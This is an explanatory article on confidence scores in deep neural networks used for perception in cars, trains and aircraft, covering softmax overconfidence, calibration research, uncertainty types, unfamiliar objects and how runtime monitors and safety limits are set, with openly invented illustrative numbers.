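# Confidence measures for deep neural networks in road vehicles, trains and aircraft

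## What a confidence score is and where a vehicle uses one

A confidence score is a number attached to a computer program's output that should indicate how reliable that output is. The programs covered here are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a learning procedure repeatedly corrects the weights using examples with known answers. Cars, trains and aircraft with automated functions use these networks mainly for perception, which turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. This description is sometimes wrong, and in operation there is no known answer to compare it with, so the rest of the vehicle has to use the confidence score to judge how far to rely on it. However, the score is often high for wrong answers too, a fault known as overconfidence.

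### From an image to a label and a score

A camera image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook developed from a Stanford course, describes how a convolutional network usually processes this grid. A small filter slides over it and computes, at each position, a weighted sum of the pixels beneath. The sums form a new grid, which the next layer filters again. Between these layers, pooling steps reduce each small patch to its largest value or its average. Training sets the filters' weights. Filters in the early layers end up resembling edge detectors, while those in later layers look more like whole objects. The last layers convert the result into one raw number per class, called a logit.

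Logits can take any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into shares of one by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

share of class k = exp(logit k) / (exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … )

Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and background, and the logits for one image are 4, 2, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 1.6 and 1.0, which are 84%, 11%, 3% and 2% of their total. The network's answer is "pedestrian", and the largest share, 0.84, is the softmax score. The calculation doesn't compare the answer with the truth. It takes very little computation, which largely explains why engineers try this score first.

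In an example with invented numbers, that network runs in a car and labels ten crops a second. Each crop is a small piece cut out of the camera image and gets one of the four labels. On a test set of 10,000 crops with known labels, the network gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. At that rate, 720 of the 36,000 labels it produces in an hour are wrong, or one every five seconds on average. The errors would come in runs, because successive crops of the same object look alike, and a run of identical mistakes is harder to smooth away than a single one. With a useful confidence score, the car could reject most of the 720 wrong labels without discarding many of the 35,280 correct ones.

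An object detector usually locates and labels objects together. Gammelli and colleagues define its output as a set of triples, each consisting of a box around an object, a class, and a score between 0 and 1. Developers compute that score in different ways. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a study of detectors for aircraft, multiplies an objectness score, for whether the box holds any object, by the probability of the class. An objectness of 0.7 and a class probability of 0.9 would give 0.63.

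A detector may produce thousands of boxes for a single image, many of them around the same object, and two filters remove most of them. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes of the same class that overlap heavily and keeps the one with the highest score; *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) measures the overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The detection threshold then removes every box whose score is below a fixed value. Because both filters use the score, it determines which detected objects reach the rest of the vehicle's software.

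### Where the score goes next

The choice of threshold can affect the path a vehicle plans. In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) ran two detectors on ten sequences from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They looked for the threshold at which a planner's path came closest to the one it would have chosen with perfect knowledge of the objects. The best threshold was 0.55 for one detector and either 0.25 or 0.15 for the other, depending on whether they used the median or the mean. A box with a score of 0.4 would therefore be discarded in the first system but passed to the planner in the second, which means that a score tells us little unless we know which detector produced it.

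In one of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's scenes, the first detector found a bus but gave it a score under 0.55, so the threshold removed it and the planner drew a path as though the road were clear. When they instead kept every box that would be dangerous if real, whatever its score, the bus came back and the path in that scene improved. Over all ten sequences, though, the mean gap between planned and ideal paths grew slightly, from 78.95 to 81.36 on their measure, because many of the restored boxes contained nothing. Ten sequences are few, and their measure tracks the quality of a path rather than its safety, as they admit. Still, lowering a threshold involves the same trade-off between recovering real objects and letting in false ones.

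Boxes that survive go to a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame so the vehicle can work out where each object is heading. A low score often means only that an object is partly hidden. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows a person whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.1 as they pass behind someone else. A tracker that ignores everything under 0.5 loses the person. ByteTrack first matches high-score boxes to existing tracks, then tries the low-score boxes on the remaining tracks, accepting a box only if it lies near the position predicted from the track's earlier motion. On part of a standard pedestrian benchmark, this cut one existing tracker's identity switches from 528 to 144. *ByteTraX* (2026), a follow-up, still blames thresholds that discard low-score detections for tracking errors.

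Sensor fusion combines the camera's detections with those from radar or lidar (a laser scanner). A designer can use the score as a weight, so that a low-scoring camera detection still counts if a radar echo supports it. If the score is too high, a wrong camera detection can outweigh a correct reading from another sensor.

The next step predicts how other road users will move, and the planner picks a path around them. Misplaced boxes, wrong labels and switched identities degrade these predictions, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of driving software, reports that useful context is also lost between modules. A planner that receives only the word "pedestrian" does not receive the 0.84 score or the 11% chance that the object is a cyclist. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based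 Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two pipelines in simulations where the vehicle's actions affect what happens next. The pipeline that carried perception uncertainty forward coped better with complex scenes. The researchers also warn that such planners may be sensitive to poor calibration, meaning stated confidence that does not match observed accuracy.

A low score can also end the automated drive. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman describe the two usual outcomes in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. At Level 3 automation, where a person must be ready to take over on request, the system alerts the driver to take back control. At Level 4, where the system must manage alone within set conditions, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

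### One number, three questions

By this point, several pieces of software have used the same score for different purposes. Engineers tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether this output is correct, whether this input is unlike the training data, and how probable each class is.

Whether an output is correct is a separate question from whether the input is unfamiliar. In the illustrative network, the 200 wrong crops came from the same source as the training data. They are in-distribution, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs would flag none of them. A network can also label an unfamiliar input correctly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, gives the example of a network trained on summer pictures that correctly labels a pedestrian in a winter coat. They argue that developers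 should judge a runtime monitor, a component that watches the network in use, by the wrong outputs it catches, because an input's familiarity does not reliably show whether it is safe.

That seems right for most purposes, but unfamiliarity matters in its own right when none of the network's possible answers is correct. Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog crossing the road when the network's training set of street scenes had no class for dogs. The illustrative network has no such class either, so its least wrong label would be "background", which a planner would ignore.

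The probability of each class tells a vehicle more than the probability that the predicted label is correct. Two image crops might both get 0.55 for "pedestrian", while the first gets 0.40 for "cyclist" and the second gets 0.40 for "background". If these probabilities are accurate, the label is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but the first crop almost certainly shows a person the car must not hit, while the second may well show empty pavement. A planner deciding whether to brake therefore needs the probabilities of all the classes, and they need to match how often each class actually occurs. Sorting good outputs from bad only requires wrong answers to score lower than right ones. A score can therefore sort outputs well but be inaccurate as a probability. For example, squaring every score would keep the order the same but make accurate probabilities wrong (0.9 would become 0.81).

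### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

Researchers also divide uncertainty by its cause, into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the input. *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* (Henne, Gansloser and colleagues) gives sensor noise and motion blur as examples. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model to use, because the training data never fully determine the choice.

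Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more exactly in *Position*. They assume that every input x has a true probability p(y|x) for each label y. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in that distribution. Epistemic uncertainty arises because nobody knows the distribution and a network has to estimate it from data. As *JUCAL* (2026) points out, someone who knew p(y|x) would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if the probability were split evenly between two classes.

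Think of a crop only a dozen pixels high, taken at dusk, where half of all crops that look like this show pedestrians and half show cyclists. More training pictures of the same sort will not help. Then think of a sharp, well-lit picture of a person on a recumbent bicycle, something missing from the training set. More training pictures would help a great deal. One network might answer "half pedestrian, half cyclist" to both. Several separately trained networks would ideally give the difference away: on the dusk crop each returns an even split, while on the recumbent bicycle some are nearly sure of one class and some of the other. For numerical predictions there is a standard formula for this, where θ stands for the weights of a particular network:

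total variance = average over θ of the variance within each network + variance over θ of the networks' mean predictions

The average variance within the networks serves as the aleatoric estimate, and the variance between their means as the epistemic one.

The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty isn't firm, because it depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which is random by ordinary standards but largely predictable for someone who knows the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* similarly argues that adding a new measurement removes some of the "irreducible" uncertainty. This helps a vehicle, which can gather more information. The dusk crop is ambiguous on its own, but the car can check its lidar, or slow down and look again from closer up.

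The estimates can also mislead. Jiménez and colleagues trained a group of networks on an artificial curve, one part of which had almost no noise but was hard to learn. The networks smoothed over that part, so the formula counted their error as noise in the data and gave a low epistemic uncertainty. Networks in a car that share a gap in their training could presumably all give the same wrong label. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that a label is right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

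### Why transport is a hard place for this

A moving vehicle cannot wait for a person to review an uncertain case, as a hospital program can when it sets a scan aside for a doctor. At 50 km/h, the car with the illustrative network travels about 1.4 metres between decisions. For a small drone, Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates of about 30 frames a second for the detector, 10 updates a second for the planner and 200 for the flight controller. Any confidence measure has to be computed within cycles like these, and Ferreira and colleagues judge that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are still too slow for real-time use.

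Some mistakes also matter far more than others. Labelling a tree as a street lamp may change nothing, as Ferreira and colleagues note, but missing a pedestrian can be fatal. Yatbaz and colleagues describe how an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian with a bicycle in 2018 after failing to detect and track the person correctly. Errors that serious are rare, so developers have few examples to test a score on. Of the 200 crops that the illustrative network got wrong, only a handful might ever have mattered.

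Conditions also change, so developers state an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Even a domain that is easy to state, such as "urban roads, daylight, no snow", covers more possible images than anyone could test. Within it, a new city or a low winter sun can cause distribution shift, a change between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. There is also often nobody ready to take over. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control back to a driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

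How much this matters depends on the vehicle. A car meets the widest variety of objects, at short range, but it can usually slow down while it collects more images. A train's obstacle detector has to monitor only the track ahead, but the train cannot steer around anything. At speed it may need a kilometre or more to stop, so the network has to recognise objects that fill only a few pixels, and every false alarm can cause a needless emergency stop. An aircraft's runway detector has one well-defined target, whose location is known from charts. The aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but if the crew or the system rejects the detection, it can climb away and try again, as long as it has enough height and fuel.

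None of these failures requires a broken part. A network can label a person "background" even when the lens is clean and the processor calculates everything correctly. Safety engineering for vehicle electronics traditionally looks for malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error, which the road standard ISO 26262 covers. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers who apply it classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, and try to reduce the unsafe ones. Henne and colleagues, writing about an earlier edition, see a role for calibrated confidence combined with the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because together they can reduce the unknown unsafe scenarios. A dead camera normally triggers a diagnostic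 alarm, but a wrong label from a working camera goes undetected unless the confidence score drops or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

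## Why the softmax score is a poor measure of confidence

The softmax score depends only on how far the largest logit stands above the others. If z₁ is the largest logit, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z₁) makes this visible:

softmax score = 1 / (1 + exp(z₂ − z₁) + exp(z₃ − z₁) + … )

Suppose the illustrative network gives a crop the logits 6, 2, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and background. The other logits are 4, 5 and 6 below the largest, so the score is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶), or 97.3%. Doubling every logit, to 12, 4, 2 and 0, raises the score to 99.96%, although the image and the label "pedestrian" are unchanged. Taken literally, the scores mean one error in about 37 such crops before the doubling and one in about 2,600 after it.

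A softmax score can serve as a probability only if the logits have the right overall scale, and ordinary training tends to make them too large. Rescaling the logits does not remove the other causes of overconfidence, which matter mainly for inputs unlike the training data.

### How training inflates the score

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single example is

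loss = −ln(share given to the correct class)

If the crop above really shows a pedestrian, its loss is 0.027 at a score of 97.3% and 0.0004 at 99.96%. The loss never reaches zero, so a training step can always reduce it slightly by widening the gaps between logits, even when the predicted label has been right for a long time.

Mistakes have the opposite effect, because larger logits increase their loss. If the crop showed a cyclist, the loss would be 4.03 with the first set of logits and 8.00 with the doubled set. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that with unlimited data the two effects would balance at exactly the right probabilities. But a real training set is finite, and a large network can learn to label nearly all of it correctly, leaving almost no mistakes to keep the logits small.

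A simplified version of the illustrative network, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose every crop gets the logits 6, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and the true class has the second-highest logit whenever the network is wrong. On a training set that the network classifies without error, doubling the logits cuts the average loss from 0.027 to 0.0004. On the 10,000 test crops, 200 of which the network gets wrong, the same doubling raises the average loss from 0.107 to 0.160 and leaves the error rate at 2%. Before the doubling, the score of 97.3% was close to the true accuracy of 98%. Afterwards the score is 99.96%, which would be accurate if the network made about 4 errors in 10,000 crops instead of 200.

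*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the average gap between softmax confidence and accuracy for several networks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the gap was 4.85 percentage points for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its gap was 16.53 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, two other modern networks had gaps of 5.48 and 6.28 points.

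One of the networks, which read house numbers, had a gap of only 0.44 points, but it made errors on only 1.98% of its test images. Its ratio of gap to error rate was similar to that of the other networks. The error rate matters when reading such gaps, because a network that is right 98% of the time cannot overstate its accuracy by more than two points on average, even if it gives 100% to every mistake.

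Guo and colleagues varied parts of the design in turn to look for causes. Adding layers, or filters in each layer, reduced errors but widened the gap. So did batch normalisation, a step that keeps the values passed between layers in a steady range. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality from these trends. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), which assessed 117,702 convolutional designs, notes that their work on architecture covered only the depth and width of a ResNet.

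"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" describes a training run in which the loss on test images began to rise partway through, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. A developer who watched only the error rate would have kept training and ended up with a better classifier but worse probabilities. The paper also reports that dividing all the logits by one fitted constant, a correction called temperature scaling, removed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy on the image datasets. This suggests that most of the error came from the overall size of the logits.

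### Newer networks are often better calibrated

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no general tendency for larger and more accurate networks to be more overconfident. Guo and colleagues' result had led many people to expect that they always would be. Two of the best-calibrated families, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolution and were also among the most accurate. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others, while MLP-Mixer mixes information between patches with simpler layers.

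Size alone did not explain the difference. Within most families, the larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on familiar images, as Guo and colleagues had found, and the best convolutional family did not match the transformers' calibration at any size tested. The amount of early training data did not explain the difference either. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their calibration gaps were 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points. Architecture is therefore the most likely explanation, though the experiments don't show which part of it helps.

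Three of the researchers had also helped to design MLP-Mixer, so independent evidence is useful here. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) scored 484 ready-made ImageNet classifiers on several measures and ranked the vision transformer first on all of them. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, reports that recent networks are often underconfident, stating less certainty than their accuracy warrants. On familiar images, ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, had larger calibration errors than the vision transformer, though temperature scaling could correct them. On altered images, it had the lowest calibration errors of all the networks compared, which weakens the idea that avoiding convolution improves calibration.

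For a vehicle, a network's behaviour on altered images may matter more than its behaviour on clean ones. Minderer and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet photographs with blur, pixelation and compression damage added at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, but calibration declined more slowly in the transformers and MLP-Mixer, and larger networks now held up better than smaller ones. Added blur only roughly approximates rain on a windscreen, so *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) studied natural changes of setting, comparing networks that label every pixel of an image. It notes that temperature scaling works on familiar data, while earlier research found that calibration degrades significantly on unfamiliar data.

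An engineer choosing a network today therefore can't assume that it is overconfident by the amounts Guo and colleagues measured, or at all, and needs to check the score on that network. A good result on familiar classes is also weak evidence of how the score behaves on inputs far from anything in the training set.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common kind of network gives near-certain scores to infinitely many inputs unlike any in its training data. The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with maximum or average pooling, that use ReLU between layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

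1. For a given input, some of the network's units output zero and the rest pass their value on. As long as that pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The pattern divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own formula.

2. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form a straight ray from the origin. This ray must eventually enter a region and stay there. If it kept changing regions for ever, it would have to return to one it had left, because there are only finitely many. But the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it, so a return is impossible.

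3. In that last region, the logit for class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the list of weights for class k in that region, the dot stands for the weighted sum, and aₖ is the constant. The gap between the largest logit and any other therefore grows in proportion to α, apart from a fixed amount.

4. As the gaps grow, every exponential in the rewritten softmax formula shrinks towards zero, and the score tends to one.

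The doubling at the start of this section is a small example of the same effect. If the constants aₖ were zero and the crop already lay in the last region, doubling its pixel values would change the logits from 6, 2, 1 and 0 to 12, 4, 2 and 0.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine an ordinarily trained network violating this condition, unless its output is constant anyway. The theorem also holds only for "almost any" x, because two classes could tie exactly along a few directions. These exceptions do little to make the softmax score more trustworthy. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem either, because dividing the logits by a constant only means that x must be moved further along the ray before the score approaches one.

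A more serious limit is that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues state. Pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1, so an image can't be multiplied by ever larger numbers. To test how much protection this maximum gives, they multiplied random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median multiplier was 8.1. They then cut every value back to the permitted range, which for a multiplier of about 8 leaves roughly seven-eighths of the values at full brightness. The network still gave 99.9% of these noise images a score above 95%.

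Extreme scores are therefore possible within the bounds of an image, though a road camera is unlikely to record this sort of noise. Hein and colleagues' tests with real pictures are more relevant. The CIFAR-10 network's average score was 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The average for blurred noise was 0.825.

They also trained a version of the network to give the same score to every class on noise and on the most misleading nearby variations of it that a search could find. This left its accuracy intact and reduced the average score on noise to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes. On house numbers the average fell to 0.263, but on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, it stayed at 0.764. Reducing overconfidence on inputs far from the training data evidently doesn't reduce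 it on unfamiliar objects that look like familiar ones, which are the more likely problem on a road.

### Objects outside the list of classes

Softmax scores always add up to one across the listed classes, so softmax has no way to express "none of these". The score for "pedestrian" estimates the probability that the crop shows a pedestrian *given that* it shows something on the list. If the outline of a fallen tree looks more like a person than like a bicycle or a car, 97% might even be a reasonable estimate of that probability. But the planner needs the probability that the crop shows a pedestrian without assuming that the object is on the list.

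A class such as "background" helps only with things that resemble the background crops in the training set. Ordinary training includes no unknown objects, so it does not teach the network to respond to them with an even split between the classes, which could serve as a warning. An even split could also come from an ambiguous crop of familiar things, like the one taken at dusk.

In tests on road data, the softmax score was rarely low for objects outside the classes the network had learned. Melotti, Premebida and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish pedestrians, cars and cyclists in image crops from KITTI and Lyft Level 5, two public collections of driving recordings. They then gave it objects from other categories, including vans, trucks, trams, trees, lampposts and people sitting down.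 In their view, an ideal network would give each of the three classes a score of one third. Instead, the highest score averaged 0.983 on the KITTI objects and 0.996 on the Lyft objects.

| Average softmax score, camera images | KITTI | Lyft Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects from classes absent in training | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Wrong labels on objects from known classes | 0.853 | 0.939 |

The network thus gave higher scores to objects that belonged to none of its classes than to familiar objects it misclassified. A threshold of 0.9 might have caught a fair number of the ordinary KITTI errors but would have let most of the unknown objects through. Using lidar depth images instead of camera images made little difference, with average scores of 0.970 and 0.996 for the unknown objects.

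Most of the unknown objects behind these averages were vehicles. In KITTI, vans, trucks and trams made up 4,519 of the 4,786. Labelling a van "car" with high confidence is a mild error, and it isn't obvious that a score of one third for "pedestrian" would be better. The other 267 objects were trees, lampposts and seated people, for which a wrong label could matter much more. Even if every vehicle had scored 1, those 267 would need to average nearly 0.7 to produce the overall figure, assuming each object counts equally. So the problem extends beyond vehicles, though the published average is not enough to determine how far.

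The same group's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection* (2021), gives a more worrying example. Melotti, Lu and colleagues trained six networks on the same three classes and showed each one a cropped image of vegetation. All six assigned it to one of the three classes with a score close to one, including a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, the designs that were well calibrated in Minderer and colleagues' comparison. Good calibration on the classes a network was trained on apparently gives little protection against objects from other classes, which makes sense because a calibration test normally contains only the trained classes.

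The group also tried several common remedies: temperature scaling, two changes to training that discourage extreme scores, and two methods that average over many variants of the network. Most of the trees, poles and seated people still received overconfident scores. The experiment covered only one network and a few kinds of object, too few to establish how the remedies compare, but the result is a reason to test any remedy on objects outside the class list before relying on it.

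### What softmax throws away

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 4 from each of the logits 6, 2, 1 and 0 gives 2, −2, −3 and −4. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by the sum, so the score is still 97.3%.

The two outputs could mean different things. If a logit measures how strongly the image matches a class, the first output suggests a strong match with "pedestrian" and some resemblance to a cyclist. The second suggests a weak match with "pedestrian" and none with any other class, roughly as one might expect for an unfamiliar object. A planner that receives only the 97.3% cannot distinguish the two cases.

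Cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax scores, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. Training therefore doesn't directly favour any particular overall level of the logits, and a low level isn't guaranteed to mean that an object is unfamiliar. Whether it does in a given network has to be tested.

Melotti and colleagues tried to recover some of this lost information in a 2022 study. They recorded how the logits for each class were distributed over the training set, then used those distributions instead of softmax to score new crops. The average score on KITTI's unknown objects dropped from 0.983 to 0.708, while the F-score, a combined measure of accuracy, fell by about one point, from 95.89 to 94.85. The result suggests that the logits contain useful information that softmax discards, but it doesn't prove that the new score is better, since a rule that reduced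 every score would also lower the average.

### Why the score works as well as it does

Despite these problems, the softmax score is of some use on unfamiliar inputs, and Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. A standard test measures how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a lower score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across published experiments, the plain softmax score is right between 75% and 99% of the time, and methods designed for this task typically add only one to five percentage points.

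Part of their explanation is that a deep network's layers learn to pick out features that separate the training classes and to suppress everything else. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of those features, or contains them in odd combinations, so the values reaching the last layer tend to be smaller. Smaller values shrink all the logits together, the reverse of the doubling described earlier. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and these shrink too, so the score falls. For example, halving logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0 gives 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and lowers the score from 97.3% to 78.9%.

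To test the filtering idea, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then fed it about 100 million random patterns. The highest-scoring patterns were noisy, but all had features resembling the digits. If the network had given high scores indiscriminately, the highest-scoring patterns would have included some without such features.

The softmax score also depends on how the classes are arranged in the last layer. Each class has its own list of weights there, which can be pictured as an arrow. In trained networks the arrows tend to have similar lengths and point well away from one another, which leaves a large zone between them where scores are low. To test whether this zone matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the arrows in various positions and trained the rest of a small network to recognise three digits. Accuracy was about 99.5%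 in every case, but only the evenly spread arrows, and those that the network could adjust, gave a score that reliably separated digits from pictures of clothing. Networks with the same test accuracy can therefore score unfamiliar inputs very differently.

Pearce and colleagues accept the proof of Hein and colleagues' theorem but doubt that it describes the usual failure. Multiplying an input is an obvious way to create an outlier when the input is a pair of numbers on a graph, but a strange thing to do to an image with a fixed brightness range. Pearce and colleagues estimated the real causes by training networks on each of five image collections and using the other four as unfamiliar data. On average, a score based on the softmax shares ordered pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images correctly 88.4% of the time, while one that measured how unusual the last layer's values were reached 92.6%.

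They attribute that improvement of 4.2 points to places where softmax gives high scores to unusual values, and to confusion between unfamiliar images and familiar but ambiguous ones. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, meaning that the last layer produces much the same values for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one. The division is only an estimate, because any weakness in their alternative score would also count as overlap. If it is roughly right, overlap would also limit any other score computed from the last layer, because no formula can distinguish two images that produce the same values there.

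Networks pretrained on ImageNet did far better in the same kind of test, averaging 99.5%. But this test used subjects with little in common, such as pets, flowers and satellite photographs. Unfamiliar objects on the road often look like familiar ones, as a van looks like a car or a seated person looks like a pedestrian. Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax may work less well on kinds of unfamiliar data they didn't study. They also say that their results don't cover calibration or images altered on purpose to cause errors.

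The softmax score can also rank images fairly well overall but separate them poorly at a particular threshold. In Hein and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the familiar CIFAR-10 image scored higher than the house number in 85% of random pairs. However, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. A car needs a similarly low threshold if it must keep nearly all its correct detections to avoid constant false alarms.

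### Good order, wrong percentages

For familiar objects, too, a score can rank outputs well and still be wrong as a probability, like the squared scores in the previous section. Conversely, if the illustrative network gave every crop a score of 98%, the scores would match its accuracy exactly but would not help to find the 200 errors.

Real scores can have both failings to some degree, and which one matters more depends on the use. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks of one family. The first had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the second had a calibration error 0.9 points lower. They assumed that a system could reject low-scoring outputs, with a fixed penalty for each rejection and a larger one for each accepted error. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as the system rejected no more than 70% of outputs. This setup suits a clinic that can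 send doubtful scans to a doctor. In a vehicle, the penalty for rejecting an output varies from moment to moment. A planner that weighs it against the chance of hitting someone has to use the percentage itself, so the calibration error affects the decision directly.

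## Setting the requirement and measuring the score

Before comparing confidence scores, a developer needs to know the requirement they must meet for the vehicle. The requirement limits both errors among the accepted outputs and false alarms, which are correct outputs that the vehicle rejects because of the score. Without the limit on false alarms, a score that made the vehicle reject every output would pass.

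### From a hazard to two limits

Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic list of harmful events and their causes, and turn each hazard into a condition that the machine can check while it runs. Ferreira and colleagues describe an easy case, a mobile robot in a factory that must not collide with people. It only has to compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. Emergency braking in a car is harder. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser distance reading doesn't show which one is ahead. Stopping for both would make the car too cautious to be usable. The decision therefore depends on the network's label, and the engineer has to work out how often an accepted label can be allowed to be wrong.

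The following example uses invented numbers. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian because the network has labelled the person "background", and the tolerable rate is one such failure in 100,000 hours of driving. The car has to brake for 20 pedestrians an hour, so it may fail once in 2 million encounters. A separate lidar system catches 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the camera misses, so the camera may miss 100 people in 2 million encounters, or one in 20,000. If heavy rain can blind both sensors at once, the lidar will catch fewer than 99 of every 100, and the camera's limit has to be stricter.

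The engineer still has to convert this limit from encounters to crops, and the result depends on how errors cluster. Suppose the car fails to brake only if the network mislabels ten crops in a row, which span one second. If errors were independent, the network could mislabel 37% of pedestrian crops, because ten errors in a row would happen only about once in 20,000 times. If a person mislabelled in one crop were mislabelled in all ten, the network could mislabel only one crop in 20,000, or 0.005%. Successive crops look alike, so the permitted rate is probably much nearer 0.005%, and a cautious engineer would start from that figure. A test on 10,000 crops would be too small to confirm a rate that low.

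The engineer has to choose what the car does when it rejects an output before setting the limit on false alarms, because the limit depends on that response. At ten decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 36 alarms an hour. If each alarm made the car brake or call on the driver, few people would leave the system switched on. Limiting alarms to one every ten hours would require a rate of one in 360,000, or about 0.0003%. But if the car only waits a tenth of a second for the next crop, thousands of rejections an hour might be acceptable.

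### Errors rather than novelty

The developer also has to decide which inputs to reject based on the score. Much of the research on runtime monitors tests whether they recognise out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in detail that monitors should instead be judged by the network errors they catch. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly. A perfect monitor accepts those inputs and rejects the rest. Two networks trained on the same data can mislabel different inputs, so they can need different monitors.

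One of their reasons is that nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No particular step marks where the pictures become out-of-distribution, but it is nearly always clear whether each label is right.

The other reason Guérin and colleagues give is that even a perfect novelty detector would be a flawed safety device. They simulated one by giving it the correct answer on whether each image was familiar. They tested it on 27 pairings of a familiar image set with an unfamiliar one, using two networks for each pairing. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered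 or adversarial versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

The share of missed errors could be far higher on a road, because these experiments added a whole collection of unfamiliar images to each test. Suppose only 50 crops of unknown objects were added to the 10,000 crops in the illustrative test set, and the network got all 50 wrong. A perfect novelty detector would catch those 50 errors but miss the 200 ordinary ones, which make up 80% of all errors.

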